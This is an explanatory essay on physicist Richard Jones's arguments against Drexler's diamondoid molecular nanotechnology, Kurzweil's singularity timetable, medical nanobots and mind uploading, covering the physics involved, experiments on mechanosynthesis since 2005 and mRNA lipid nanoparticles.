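# Richard Jones's critique of Drexlerian nanotechnology, mind uploading and the singularity

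## Richard Jones and the forecasts he disputes

Richard A. L. Jones is a British physicist who studies polymers, the long chain molecules that make up plastics, rubber and much of living tissue. Since 2004 he has argued against linked forecasts that engineers will soon build products atom by atom with molecule-sized machines, and that such machines will read out human brains so that people can live on as computer programs. Both forecasts are part of a broader expectation of a technological singularity, a time when technical progress, usually through self-improving AI, becomes so fast that no one can foresee what follows. They are popular in transhumanism, a movement that expects and welcomes a fundamental change in human nature through technology. Jones's objections start from the physics of very small objects in warm water, a subject close to his own laboratory work.

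Jones took his first degree and doctorate at Cambridge, spent two years at Cornell, became a lecturer at Cambridge in 1989 and moved to Sheffield in 1998. His experiments concern polymer molecules at surfaces and in very thin films, and the Royal Society elected him a Fellow in 2006. From June 2007 he spent three days a week advising the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the British government's main funder of physical science, on its nanotechnology strategy (Nanowerk, *UK funding agency appoints strategic advisor for nanotechnology*, 2007). He kept that post until 2009 and has since written a good deal on innovation policy and Britain's weak productivity growth. In 2020 he moved to Manchester. He retired in September 2025 and is now an emeritus professor there, according to his page *About Richard Jones*.

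His main work on the subject for general readers is the book *Soft Machines: Nanotechnology and Life* (2004). A soft machine is a natural or artificial device, nanometres (billionths of a metre) in scale, that works by being flexible and using random molecular motion, as proteins do. The molecular biologist David Goodsell, reviewing the book for American Scientist (2005), called that random motion the book's "mantra". Jones has also written a blog called Soft Machines since 2004. He wrote *Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture* (2008) for a special issue on the singularity that the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published in June 2008. *Against Transhumanism* (2016) is a free 54-page e-book that Jones compiled from earlier essays with light editing, according to his post releasing it. It had more than 10,000 downloads in about three months, according to the Soft Machines post *Against transhumanism*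 (2016), though Jones allowed that some of the readers might be bots.

### Drexler's machines

Most products sold as nanotechnology, such as stain-resistant trousers, better sun creams and reinforced tennis rackets, use improved versions of ordinary materials. In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), Jones used a separate term, "radical nanotechnology", for the far more ambitious idea of working machines of any design at the nanometre scale.

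The best-known design is by Eric Drexler, an American engineer who described machines that work with atomic precision in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and set out their engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). His proposal, molecular nanotechnology (MNT), is to build products atom by atom with rigid, computer-controlled machines of molecular size. The machines have cogs, gears and bearings much like those in a factory. The main material is diamondoid, a stiff, diamond-like network of strongly bonded atoms. If such machines worked, a manufacturer would need only raw atoms and a file listing where each one goes.

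Jones uses a replacement pancreas to show how many atoms would have to be placed. A human cell has about 10^14 atoms and a pancreas has at least 80 billion cells, so building one means placing roughly 8 × 10^24 atoms. A single machine placing a million atoms a second would need some 250 billion years. Drexler's first answer was the assembler, a machine that could copy itself. Starting from one assembler, 83 doublings would produce more assemblers than the pancreas has atoms. The same exponential growth led to the fear of "grey goo", in which runaway copiers consume the living world. Drexler later said that molecular nanotechnology does not need self-copying machines, and he and his colleagues now describe a nanofactory with huge numbers of tiny fixed production lines.

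Jones and Drexler agree that Drexler's most persuasive argument that his version of nanotechnology is possible is that cells already use molecular machines. The ribosome, found in every cell, joins amino acids into a protein in exactly the order that a genetic message specifies. Muscles run on molecular motors. Drexler reasoned that if evolution built such machines blindly, from materials as poor as protein and fat, engineers should be able to do much better with deliberate design and diamond.

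### Kurzweil's timetable

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and AI researcher, predicted when Drexler's machines would arrive. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected full molecular nanotechnology around 2025, superhuman AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, according to *The slow road to digital matter*, a Soft Machines post Jones wrote twenty years after the book.

Nanotechnology comes first in that sequence because the rest of the forecast depends on it in two ways. First, a superhuman AI is software and needs some way to act on the physical world. MNT would provide one, since a machine that can arrange atoms under program control could turn a design almost directly into an object. Second, Kurzweil expects nanobots, robots small enough to travel in the bloodstream, to repair the body cell by cell and read out the state of the brain. That readout would make mind uploading possible,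 which means simulating a person's brain on a computer closely enough to reproduce their behaviour and identity. Kurzweil sees this as the way to personal immortality.

So fast progress in AI, which Jones does not deny, supports only part of the forecast. Many in Silicon Valley reply that a sufficiently capable AI will develop MNT itself. Jones doubts this. He writes that the reply might be plausible if politics or lack of money held the field back, but that an AI may not help much if the original design drew the wrong lessons from biology.

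When Jones announced his IEEE Spectrum article in the Soft Machines post *Coming soon (or not)* (2008), the transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov objected in the comments that most people who call themselves singularitarians reject many of Kurzweil's ideas. Anissimov used "singularity" to mean only the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Jones answered that critics have to address the published views of a movement's most prominent spokesman. He also conceded that one could construct a singularity without Drexler's machines, and said he might have different arguments against that. His main target was mechanical nanotechnology, and his case against it does not rule out a singularity achieved purely through software. He is more tentative about AI. Reviewing the year 2025 on Soft Machines, he wrote that he did not think anyone, "least of all me", knew how the story would play out.

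### Physics at the scale of a cell

Pictures of nanobots often show a miniature submarine in a blood vessel. Jones says they look absurd to a physicist because the artist has shrunk the machine and forgotten that the physics changes with size. The main problems for such a small machine are that water is effectively very thick, everything shakes, and surfaces stick.

Newton's second law is the place to begin:

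m dv/dt = F

Here F is the total force on an object, m is its mass, v is its velocity and t is time, so dv/dt is the rate at which the velocity changes. If F is zero, v stays constant. A ship glides a long way after its engines stop because the drag of the water is small compared with the ship's momentum.

A tiny particle in a liquid obeys the same law, but two forces from the liquid now dominate. Physicists write them out in the Langevin equation:

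m dv/dt = −γv + random force

The symbols m, v and t mean what they did before. The friction coefficient γ is the liquid's drag per unit of velocity, and the minus sign shows that drag opposes the motion. For a sphere, γ = 6πηa, where η is the liquid's viscosity and a is the sphere's radius. The random force is the net push from the liquid's molecules, which strike the particle unevenly from all sides. It averages to zero over time but never stops. A motor or an outside magnet would add another term.

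How much does the drag matter? The Reynolds number, Re, compares the effect of inertia with that of viscosity:

Re = ρvL/η

In this formula ρ is the liquid's density, v the object's speed and L its length. Water has a density of about 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre and a viscosity of about 0.001 pascal-seconds. Take an object 1 micrometre (a millionth of a metre) long, about the size of a bacterium, moving at 10 micrometres a second:

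Re = (1,000 × 0.00001 × 0.000001) / 0.001 = 0.00001

For a 100-metre submarine moving at 10 metres a second, the same calculation gives a Reynolds number of a billion. At a Reynolds number of 0.00001, inertia has almost no effect. Once the push stops, drag removes most of an object's velocity in a time of about m/γ, its mass divided by its drag coefficient. For a sphere 1 micrometre across with the density of water, that is about 60 billionths of a second. The sphere coasts less than a hundredth of the width of an atom in that time, so nothing that relies on gliding will work at this scale.

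The random force produces Brownian motion, the random movement of small objects caused by the thermal motion of molecules. The 1-dimensional average squared distance that a particle wanders in time t is 2kTt/γ, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and T is the absolute temperature. The effect is much stronger for smaller objects. At room temperature, the 1-micrometre sphere takes about a second to wander its own width, while a sphere 10 nanometres across, the size of a large protein, takes about a millionth of a second. An object that small could only be steered by repeatedly correcting its course, because the surrounding water keeps changing it.

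The parts inside a machine shake as well. If a part sits on a support of stiffness κ, its average squared displacement is kT/κ, so stiff materials help, which is a point in favour of diamond. Cooling has a limited effect because the size of the vibration falls only with the square root of the absolute temperature. Jones noted in the 2008 discussion that cooling with liquid nitrogen to about 77 K only halves it.

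Stickiness matters more at small scales because weight and inertia depend on an object's volume, while the short-range attraction between two solids depends on the area of the surfaces facing each other. An object shrunk a millionfold in length has a million times more surface relative to its volume. Jones wrote in Physics World that a nanosubmarine would probably stick to the first surface it met. The moving parts of a very small machine may seize for the same reason.

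Anissimov pointed out that nobody proposes to run assemblers inside the body, and that factories would make the medical robots elsewhere, in conditions that suit the machinery. A factory without water would have no viscosity problem, though heat would still shake its parts and surfaces would still attract each other. Jones accepted the distinction, but replied that the robots' own power supply, sensors and computers follow the same mechanical design and would have to work in blood.

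### A different design, and a later date

Cells make use of all these conditions. Brownian motion moves their components through the water until matching surfaces meet and surface forces hold them together, a process called self-assembly. Proteins do mechanical work by changing shape. Jones therefore reverses Drexler's argument from biology. Billions of years of evolution have fitted soft materials to the physics of their scale, even though they look like a handicap to an engineer used to working with steel. A machine of rigid parts has to work against the conditions that a protein exploits.

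That inference is reasonable but not proof. Evolution can only modify what already exists, using materials that organisms can make, so the lack of diamond gears in nature does not show that they would fail. Jones recognized this, writing in 2004 that to know whether a different form of life could outperform ours, one would have to know how many times life began and how many alternative schemes failed. He closed *Soft Machines* by saying he would be "very surprised" if people could do better than biology.

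Jones accepts that radical nanotechnology is possible. The transhumanist Giulio Prisco, in his *Review of 'Against Transhumanism' by Richard Jones* (2016), quotes *Soft Machines* as saying that it "will be developed, but not necessarily along the path proposed by Drexler". Even the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, describes Jones as following Drexler's lead on the argument from cells in *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?* Jones also does not claim that Drexler's machines break any physical law.

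Jones disputes Drexler's design, which he called the least likely of the available routes to deliver results. He told Open Philanthropy (2014), an American grant-maker, that his priority for the next fifty years would probably be soft nanotechnology for precise interventions in biological processes. He also thinks Drexler's largely theoretical work underestimated the practical obstacles. He listed six of them in 2005 and has seen little progress on them since.

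Jones also disputes the dates. In 2008 he wrote that the nanotechnology then under way was unlikely to bring about the transhumanists' transformation, "Not in the next century, anyway." Kurzweil forecast full molecular nanotechnology for 2025, but it has not arrived. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a Californian start-up that wants to put charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and use magnetic coils in a cap to read and stimulate neurons. Oreskovic reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026) that the company was still doing pre-clinical work, including some experiments on mice, and that the cap it showed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up.

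## Drexler's diamond machines and Jones's six objections

### What cells prove

Jones accepts Drexler's argument that cells prove molecular machines are possible, but thinks it shows this only for machines that work like those in cells. He explained this at a public debate at the University of Nottingham on 26 August 2005. Scott, Jones and Moriarty (2005) published the proceedings as *Nanotechnology*.

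One of Jones's main examples was ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel. Protons flowing across a membrane turn a shaft in the enzyme, and the shaft drives the chemical reaction. The parts are made of floppy protein, and water molecules constantly knock them about, yet Jones put the enzyme's efficiency at more than 95%. He thinks it works so well because it exploits these collisions. Muscle proteins also exploit collisions with the surrounding water, which make them change shape.

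Self-assembly also relies on Brownian motion to bring matching parts together by chance. Drexler accounts for this motion in his designs by using very stiff materials to keep each part in place.

John Storrs Hall, chief scientist of Nanorex, which wrote simulation software for Drexler's kind of machine, drew the opposite lesson from the same enzyme. He said that cats have no wheels and fish have no propellers, but bacteria have propellers and ATP synthase has a shaft and an electric motor. He argued that since evolution produced rotary machinery only at the nanoscale, physics at that scale must favour mechanical engineering. He also said that people are clever enough to design gears and bearings but not the inside of a cell.

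Hall's examples show that a shaft can turn at this scale, but they are all made of flexible protein and work in water, so they do not show that a rigid shaft can. Jones's examples do not rule out a rigid shaft either. The argument from biology therefore does not settle the question, which has to be judged on the engineering in *Nanosystems*.

Jones treats *Nanosystems* with respect. In the Soft Machines post *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* (2004), he wrote that the book contains no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate it, and that its proposals "do not obviously break physical laws". But he complained that later research had overtaken some of its estimates and that many vital components were still "black boxes", with a function but no worked-out design.

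A year later he turned these complaints into a list in the Soft Machines post *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* (2005). For each problem he named research that could help settle it. In the comments he compared the list to a referee's report on a $50 million proposal. He would reject the proposal, award $2 million for preliminary studies and ask the applicants to come back in two years.

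### Parts that keep their shape and place

Jones's first objection is that the parts might not be chemically stable. A molecular gear is a small, oddly shaped cluster of atoms designed in modelling software, which treats a structure as stable if each atom has its normal number of bonds and no bond is too distorted. Jones doubted that this rule holds for gears, because their bonds are strained and so many of their atoms are at the surface. Atoms at a clean surface lack neighbours on one side and often shift into a new pattern, a process called reconstruction. Some small diamond clusters, for example, are most stable with a coat of graphite-like carbon.

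A part can still be useful if it is not in its most stable form, provided that its atoms rarely cross the energy barrier to a better one. The rate of crossing is roughly:

rate = ν exp(−E/kT)

Here E is the height of the barrier, kT measures the thermal energy, as before, and ν is the number of times a second the atoms vibrate against the barrier, about 10^13. If the barrier is 1.5 electronvolts, somewhat less than half the energy of a typical carbon-carbon bond, the average wait is about 50,000 years at 300 K but only nine days at 400 K. A part that is safe in a cool machine could therefore fail in a hot one. Jones asked for quantum-chemistry calculations on specific machine parts, followed by simulations in which bonds can break and form. A supporter of MNT replied in the comments that reconstruction would rule out many structures, but that engineers might also learn to use it.

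Thermal noise is the second challenge. Since the average squared displacement of a supported part is kT/κ, its typical displacement σ is:

σ = √(kT/κ)

At 300 K, kT is about 4.1 × 10^−21 joules. A stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a displacement of about 0.02 nanometres, and a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre gives about 0.2 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart, so the stiffer support could hold a tool over a chosen atom, but the softer one would let it move to the next.

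*Nanosystems* applies this reasoning to the tip of a molecular positioner, the arm that would hold a reactive molecule over the workpiece, and shows that the uncertainty in the tip's position can be smaller than an atom. Jones calls this necessary but not sufficient, because a machine has many other moving parts that must fit together while all of them flex. Their mountings flex too, although the simulations of the time held them fixed. Flexibility also adds up along a chain of parts. Ten parts in a row, each with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, have a combined stiffness of 1 newton per metre, and the displacement at the end rises to about 0.06 nanometres. Jones wanted simulations of fairly complex machines at realistic temperatures, with the mountings free to shake.

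### Heat, power and stray molecules

The third challenge is friction, which supporters of MNT expected to be very low because the surfaces would be atomically perfect and free of foreign molecules. Jones agreed that clean diamond surfaces slide easily, especially if their crystal patterns do not line up. But he found that the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* were much lower than those from molecular simulations, including one that Harrison and colleagues published in 1992. At this scale, friction transfers energy from the intended motion to random vibrations of the atoms, or heat. This happens whenever a bond stretches so far that the force is no longer proportional to the extension.

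Hall answered with simulations in which a bearing turning about a billion times a second needed almost no torque once up to speed, and a planetary gear could be more than 90% efficient. He thought careful design could achieve well over 99%, though a bad design would overheat in milliseconds. David Forrest, president of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, added that the measured friction between nested carbon nanotubes was extremely low.

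Heat could still be a problem at those efficiencies, because Hall also expected a million to a billion times the power density of ordinary machines. At a million times the density, a 1% loss would heat each cubic centimetre with 10,000 times the total power of the same volume of an ordinary machine. A single gear could shed its heat quickly, but a factory packed with gears might not.

The simulations were also uncertain. The physicist Peter Feibelman said from the audience that force fields, the formulas a simulation uses for the forces between atoms, were typically terrible. Hall largely agreed, and said he would not trust his life to the one he was developing until experiments had confirmed it. Jones asked supporters to start from the new research on nanoscale friction and then simulate simple motor-driven machines.

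The fourth challenge concerns that motor. The high power estimates rest on an electrostatic design in *Nanosystems* that works like a Van de Graaff generator in reverse. Its rotor gains and loses charge through electrical contact with materials that hold electrons with different strengths. Jones objected that the book does not specify the materials, and that any metal would probably have an unstable surface. Philip Moriarty, a Nottingham physicist who moves single atoms with microscopes, pointed out that metal atoms also move around a lot at room temperature.

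The motor's contacts would stick if they touched, so electrons have to tunnel across a narrow gap. A tunnelling current typically falls about tenfold for every 0.1 nanometres added to the gap. Thermal movement of 0.02 nanometres would change the current by a factor of about 1.6, and movement of 0.2 nanometres by a factor of 100. Jones asked for a design detailed down to the atom, and for tests of it.

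Forrest replied that Alex Zettl and colleagues had already built a nanoscale motor, with a gold rotor on nested carbon nanotubes. It shows that such small electric rotors can turn, but it is driven by voltages on external electrodes, so it does not test Drexler's charging scheme. Hall also preferred external electrodes, perhaps with nanotubes for wires, and said that he and Drexler were still discussing the details.

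The fifth challenge concerns what Drexler calls the eutactic environment, a sealed interior where the machinery controls the position and path of every molecule. A stray molecule could stick to an exposed surface, react and cause permanent damage. The interior therefore needs an extreme vacuum, yet raw materials have to enter and products have to leave. Jones told the Nottingham audience that he could imagine the technology working in an ultra-high vacuum at 3 K. He thought it would be far harder to isolate a machine that had to do useful work in the outside world.

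Forrest described the proposed inlet, a sorting rotor, which is a wheel with pockets that fit one kind of molecule and carry it in from the liquid outside. Jones considered the design a rough sketch. The main evidence for it comes from pumps in cell membranes, which are soft machines and make mistakes. A calcium pump is fairly selective for calcium over sodium, which is enough for a cell.

An inlet that took in a million molecules a second and made one mistake in a million would admit a contaminant every second, which is too many for a sealed factory. Several rotors in series could do far better if their mistakes were independent. Jones asked for a molecular design, in rigid materials, that would let in a chosen molecule and completely exclude water and oxygen. Forrest conceded that his answer assumed an existing ability to build with atomic precision. He also said that hydrogen would slowly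 diffuse through the walls and that a cosmic ray would occasionally disable a conveyor belt.

### The first machine

The sixth challenge is how to get from present technology to the first diamond machine. Drexler prefers to begin with soft, biology-like systems and move on to diamond later. Jones, who works on soft systems, cannot see how that transition would happen, because soft machines need water and Brownian motion, while a diamond machine has to keep water out and withstand Brownian motion. He asked for a concrete proposal and joined the working group for a technology roadmap that the Foresight Institute was preparing. Moriarty thought Drexler's route even less likely to succeed than a direct one.

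Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two American theorists, favoured the direct route, mechanosynthesis, which makes chemical bonds by mechanically placing atoms or molecules at chosen positions. They planned to use a scanning probe microscope, which moves a very sharp tip just above a surface and can detect single atoms. With colleagues, they used quantum chemistry to design tips that could place a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. A computational physicist who reviewed these studies in the essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023) saw no obvious problems with their methods, but found that every item on the project's publication list was theoretical or computational. Moriarty had earlier complained at Nottingham that such calculations covered a small cluster of atoms at the end of the tip and left out the structure holding it.

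Forrest's best experimental evidence came from Cornell in 1999, where Lee and Ho used a microscope tip to pick up a single carbon monoxide molecule from a silver surface and bond it to an iron atom at 13 K. Moriarty objected that electric current had driven this reaction, whereas mechanosynthesis is supposed to work through position and force. Nobody had yet taken the most basic step, pulling one hydrogen atom off a diamond surface. Hall had said the field had met no "showstopper", meaning proof that something could not be done. Feibelman answered that there were "no showstarters". The two sides disagreed about whether critics had to prove the idea impossible or supporters had to show one step working.

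Some defenders of MNT say that Jones attacks an outdated version of it, because its supporters have known since the 1990s that Drexler's first designs were naive. That is a weak reply to Jones's 2005 list, which deals with the detailed engineering in *Nanosystems* and with then-new tool-tip calculations and Nanorex simulations. Forrest gave a better answer when he said it matters little whether the machines turn out hard or soft if they can do what molecular manufacturing promises. But this gives up the argument over design, and soft machines would then have to match the promised performance.

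### Experiments since 2005

In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council gave Moriarty £1.53 million over five years to test mechanosynthesis on diamond. The project grew out of his discussions with Freitas. His group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poorly resolved images. Whenever the tip lost its atomic shape, they had to move it to a metal sample, restore it and bring it back. On silicon, they could often restore the tip by pressing it gently into the surface.

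They switched to silicon after about a year and had much more success. Silicon atoms at a surface pair up into tilted dimers, with one atom higher than the other. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (2026) describes how an atomic force microscope can flip the tilt using only the force of its tip.

Even so, according to GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014*, Moriarty said that nobody had built a three-dimensional object atom by atom while controlling the path of each atom. He thought, "speaking optimistically", that researchers might use microscopes to build small ones in about 30 years.

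The clearest progress since then has come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. Researchers have seldom known how the atoms at the end of a microscope tip are arranged. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team avoided this problem by reversing the usual set-up. Their probe ends in a flat, clean silicon crystal, and tall molecules stand on the surface facing it. Each molecule works as a sharp tip that can both image the crystal and react with it. The molecule has a stiff cage in the middle, three legs that grip the surface, and a pair of carbon atoms on top, capped with iodine.

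To take a hydrogen atom from the crystal, the researchers remove the iodine with a voltage, leaving a very reactive carbon atom. They line it up with the chosen hydrogen, set the voltage to zero and bring the two together, moving 0.05 nanometres closer on each attempt. The hydrogen faces an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts at a distance, but the barrier disappears when the two atoms are close enough, and the hydrogen moves to the carbon. This worked in 27 of 28 trials. Moriarty had said in 2005 that hydrogen-coated silicon would be as good a test as hydrogen-coated diamond, so the experiment meets one version of his demand.

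In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) then used the method at 4 K to add material. They placed nine pairs of carbon atoms on silicon in an X, and also lengthened pairs into chains of four atoms. Building two such chains side by side took four steps, which succeeded in 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of attempts, so the chance of all four succeeding in a row is about 70%. Even at 97% a step, 100 steps in a row would succeed only about one time in twenty, so a larger structure would need a way to correct errors.

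Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, made a start on that. Placing carbon on bare silicon worked only 54% of the time. But they designed a molecule that removed a silicon atom in all 63 trials at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K. They used it to remove a stray atom left by an earlier step. Their results also illustrate Jones's first challenge. When they removed silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms around the gaps rearranged themselves into a new dimer, even at 4 K.

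The Ottawa experiments are progress on Jones's sixth challenge, because they give Freitas and Merkle's route a working first stage. They do not include a gear, a motor or an inlet, and they use silicon rather than diamond. They also take place in ultra-high vacuum and at low temperature, and cooling to 4 K cuts thermal displacement to about a ninth of its room-temperature value.

### Why progress has been slow

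Jones discussed three explanations in the Soft Machines post *The slow road to digital matter*. Many supporters prefer a political one, that a conservative scientific establishment blocked the research. Jones does not believe it. He argues that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is good for a scientist's career, and that the angriest disputes were American and could not have stopped anyone in China. The funding history mostly supports him. A British public body paid for a direct test of diamond mechanosynthesis, and the Canadian government helped pay for the Ottawa work. But the British grant was small for such an ambitious goal, so lack of money may have slowed the field without anyone blocking it. Jones said in 2005 that few scientists applied for such money because few thought MNT had the remotest chance of working.

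The practical explanation is that supporters underestimated the difficulty. Moriarty's ten months with diamond fit this well. So does the timetable of Freitas and Merkle's project, which called for mastering large-scale atom-by-atom assembly by 2023 and having commercial nanofactories by 2030.

The third, conceptual explanation is that Drexler saw that cells prove molecular machines possible but copied the wrong engineering. Jones points to two fields that took more from cells and have produced working laboratory devices. One is molecular motors, for which Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The other is DNA nanotechnology, founded by Ned Seeman, in which researchers choose the sequences of DNA strands so that matching stretches bind and the strands assemble themselves into a planned shape. Many copies can form at once, whereas the Ottawa microscope makes one change at a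 time.

DNA nanotechnology has its own limits. Jones notes that it works with a restricted range of materials. In 2014, Moriarty said that researchers had very little idea how to get from self-assembled structures of 20 nanometres to ones of a millimetre. The pieces also have to bind weakly at first, so they can slide into place, and strongly afterwards, so the product holds together.

The practical explanation has the best support, because the same method that made little progress on diamond has worked on silicon. The conceptual explanation is harder to test. Soft methods have gone further so far, but few groups have attempted mechanosynthesis, and the Ottawa results show that positioning molecules mechanically to make them react works in a cold vacuum. Jones's objection is strongest for machines that have to run in warm water, and nobody has yet tried to build a diamondoid machine for those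 conditions.

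## Medical nanobots and mind uploading

### A robot in the bloodstream

The nanobots that Kurzweil expects to repair the body and read the brain would have to work in warm blood. The narrowest blood vessels are between 5 and 10 micrometres wide, so a robot small enough to pass through all of them could not be much bigger than a bacterium.

Supporters agree with Jones that such a robot could not coast. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, used the example of a scallop, which swims by opening its shell slowly and snapping it shut, gliding forward a little each time. In a liquid where viscosity dominates, a swimmer that only retraces its own movement ends up where it started. Freitas cited an estimate that a robot driven by a vibrating fin cannot overcome drag if it is shorter than about 6 millimetres. A nanobot would need to move in another way, such as by rotating a screw-shaped tail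 as a bacterium does.

Steering is harder, because Brownian motion turns a small object as well as moving it. A sphere loses its original direction in a time of roughly:

τ = 8πηa³/kT

As before, η is the liquid's viscosity, a is the sphere's radius and kT is the thermal energy. Because the radius is cubed, a sphere a tenth as wide loses its direction a thousand times sooner. In water, a sphere 1 micrometre across loses its direction in about 0.8 seconds. If it swims at 10 micrometres a second, it covers about 8 micrometres in that time. At the same speed, a sphere 100 nanometres across covers about 8 nanometres before losing its direction, less than a tenth of its own width.

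Jones and his colleagues at Sheffield studied particles that propel themselves by a chemical reaction on one side. Jones explained in *Challenges in Soft Nanotechnology* (2009) that the particles travel straight at first and then wander at random, though faster than unpowered particles. Smaller particles would need much faster reactions. A robot that could sense its surroundings might still find its way, as some bacteria do when they follow a chemical to its source.

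The robot must also deal with proteins, which stick to almost everything. In his IEEE Spectrum article, which the Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* quotes at length, Jones asked what would stop proteins from clogging a nanobot's gears. Freitas and Merkle replied that engineers can coat surfaces to keep proteins off, that microscopic diamond is biocompatible, and that the gears would sit inside sealed housings.

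Jones answered them in 2009 in the post *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*. The usual coating, a layer of water-soluble polymer chains, works well in the laboratory but poorly in the body, where drug capsules coated with it still disappear from the blood fairly quickly. Diamond-like coatings on implants do not poison cells or cause clots, but proteins still stick to them. The implants are safe because a harmless protein, albumin, settles on them in preference to one that promotes clotting. On a robot, however, the layer of protein would cover the sensors.

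Jones answered the argument for sealed housings by comparing the robot with a computer chip. A chip can leave the clean room where it was made because only electrical signals cross its casing. But a medical robot has to exchange molecules with the blood, so it needs a selective inlet, which nobody has designed in detail. This is his strongest reply because it applies even if the factory is perfectly clean.

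The number of robots is also a problem, because one for each neuron in a human brain would mean about 100 billion. As with the replacement pancreas, making that many would require either self-copying machines or a nanofactory before the first patient's brain could be scanned.

Kurzweil also relied on two experiments to show that electronics could communicate with neurons without touching them. Jones looked both up. In one, Peter Fromherz of the Max Planck Institute exchanged signals between neurons and transistors, but the neurons grew directly on the transistors in a flat layer. In the other, researchers attached quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals, to the surface of neurons. They suggested only that such devices might one day control a neuron.

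### More like a bacterium

Jones thinks that a working nanobot would have more in common with a bacterium than with a submarine. In an ordinary robot, sensors send data to a central computer, which sends commands to motors. In some simple robots made from DNA, the same molecules sense, process information and move. Their structure and surroundings determine what they do, so no one loads a program into them. In *Even more debate on transhumanism*, a page of posts from his blog, Jones noted that bacteria work on similar general principles, but he was not sure that this was the only way to build a nanobot.

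He has suggested two ways to do this. In 2004 he proposed using genetic engineering to strip a real bacterium down to its useful parts. Ten years later he discussed building one from scratch. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), if he had £100 million he would hire experts on molecular motors, chemical fuels and chemical computing, and would consider how to make "something like artificial bacteria". He said these would be similar in some ways to grey goo.

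The most successful nanomedicines so far, the COVID-19 vaccines from BioNTech and Moderna, are much simpler than a bacterium. They use messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries the instructions for making a protein, to make cells produce a piece of the virus. The body destroys stray RNA, so the vaccines wrap it in lipid nanoparticles, tiny balls of fat-like molecules. Jones described how the vaccines work in *Nanomedicine comes of age with mRNA vaccines*, written when the first trial results came out in 2020.

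The particles have four main lipid ingredients. One resembles the lipids in a cell's membrane. The second, cholesterol, makes the wrapping more stable. The third carries a polymer chain that gives the particle a "hairy coat" and helps it avoid the body's defences. The fourth becomes positively charged in acid. To make the particles, manufacturers dissolve the lipids in alcohol and the RNA in slightly acidic water, then mix the two. The charged lipid attracts the negatively charged RNA, and the particles assemble themselves around it.

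The same lipid helps the RNA get into the cell. Jones says it opens a gap in the cell's outer membrane. In the more usual account, the cell first takes the particle into an acidic compartment, where the lipid regains its charge and breaks open the compartment's wall. In both accounts, the device responds to its surroundings without a motor or a computer, which supports Jones's view of which designs work in the body.

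But lipid nanoparticles do not steer. When injected into a vein, the vast majority go to the liver, according to Stanford Medicine's *Special delivery* (2022). That suited Onpattro, an earlier RNA drug that silences a faulty gene in liver cells. The vaccines avoid much of the problem because doctors inject them into muscle. To read a brain, the particles would need far better targeting and a way to record and transmit data.

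### The case against uploading

In *Your mind will not be uploaded* (2014), Jones turned from nanobots to uploading itself. To count as an upload, he wrote, a simulation would have to predict the person's future behaviour accurately and convince an outside observer that it had captured their identity. He admitted that this test skips some deep questions, such as whether the copy would be the same person. He thought it highly probable that no one then alive would be uploaded. He was also sceptical that uploading would ever be possible, but much less certain.

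Jones's argument begins with the connectome, the map of all the connections between neurons in a nervous system. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. About 100,000 miles of fibre connect the neurons. By 2014 biologists had mapped the complete nervous system of only one animal, the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons.

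The brain's thinnest fibres are hundreds of nanometres wide. An electron microscope can trace them, but only through thin slices of dead tissue. Magnetic resonance imaging works on a living brain, but its resolution is closer to a millimetre. Jones expected someone to map a dead person's whole brain within decades. Uploading a living person would require another way to read the brain, so supporters of uploading turn to nanobots.

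Some transhumanists hope instead to have their brains frozen until the technology exists. Jones accepted that tissue in a glassy state at −192°C would keep almost indefinitely. But he doubted that the molecular details would survive the delay between death and deep freezing, or the freezing itself.

Even a perfect map would leave out much of what a simulation needs. The standard equation for the voltage across a neuron's membrane, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley developed, has this form:

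C dV/dt = I − Σ g(V − E)

V is the voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and I is the current coming in. The sum Σ covers each kind of ion channel, a protein pore that lets charged atoms through. For each kind, g measures how easily current passes and E is the voltage at which the current stops. A connectome shows which neurons can contribute to I but not the values of g, which depend on how many channels the membrane has and how many are open. Synapses also have settings that differ from one to the next and change as the brain learns.

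Engineers can simulate a phone's processor without tracking its electrons because the chip has a digital abstraction layer, a level at which ones and zeros alone describe what it does. Jones pointed out that no two processors have exactly the same arrangement of atoms, but designers gave the transistors clear thresholds so that small physical differences do not change a one into a zero. He argued that a brain has no digital abstraction layer, because nobody designed it to have one. The brain's activity also keeps changing its physical structure.

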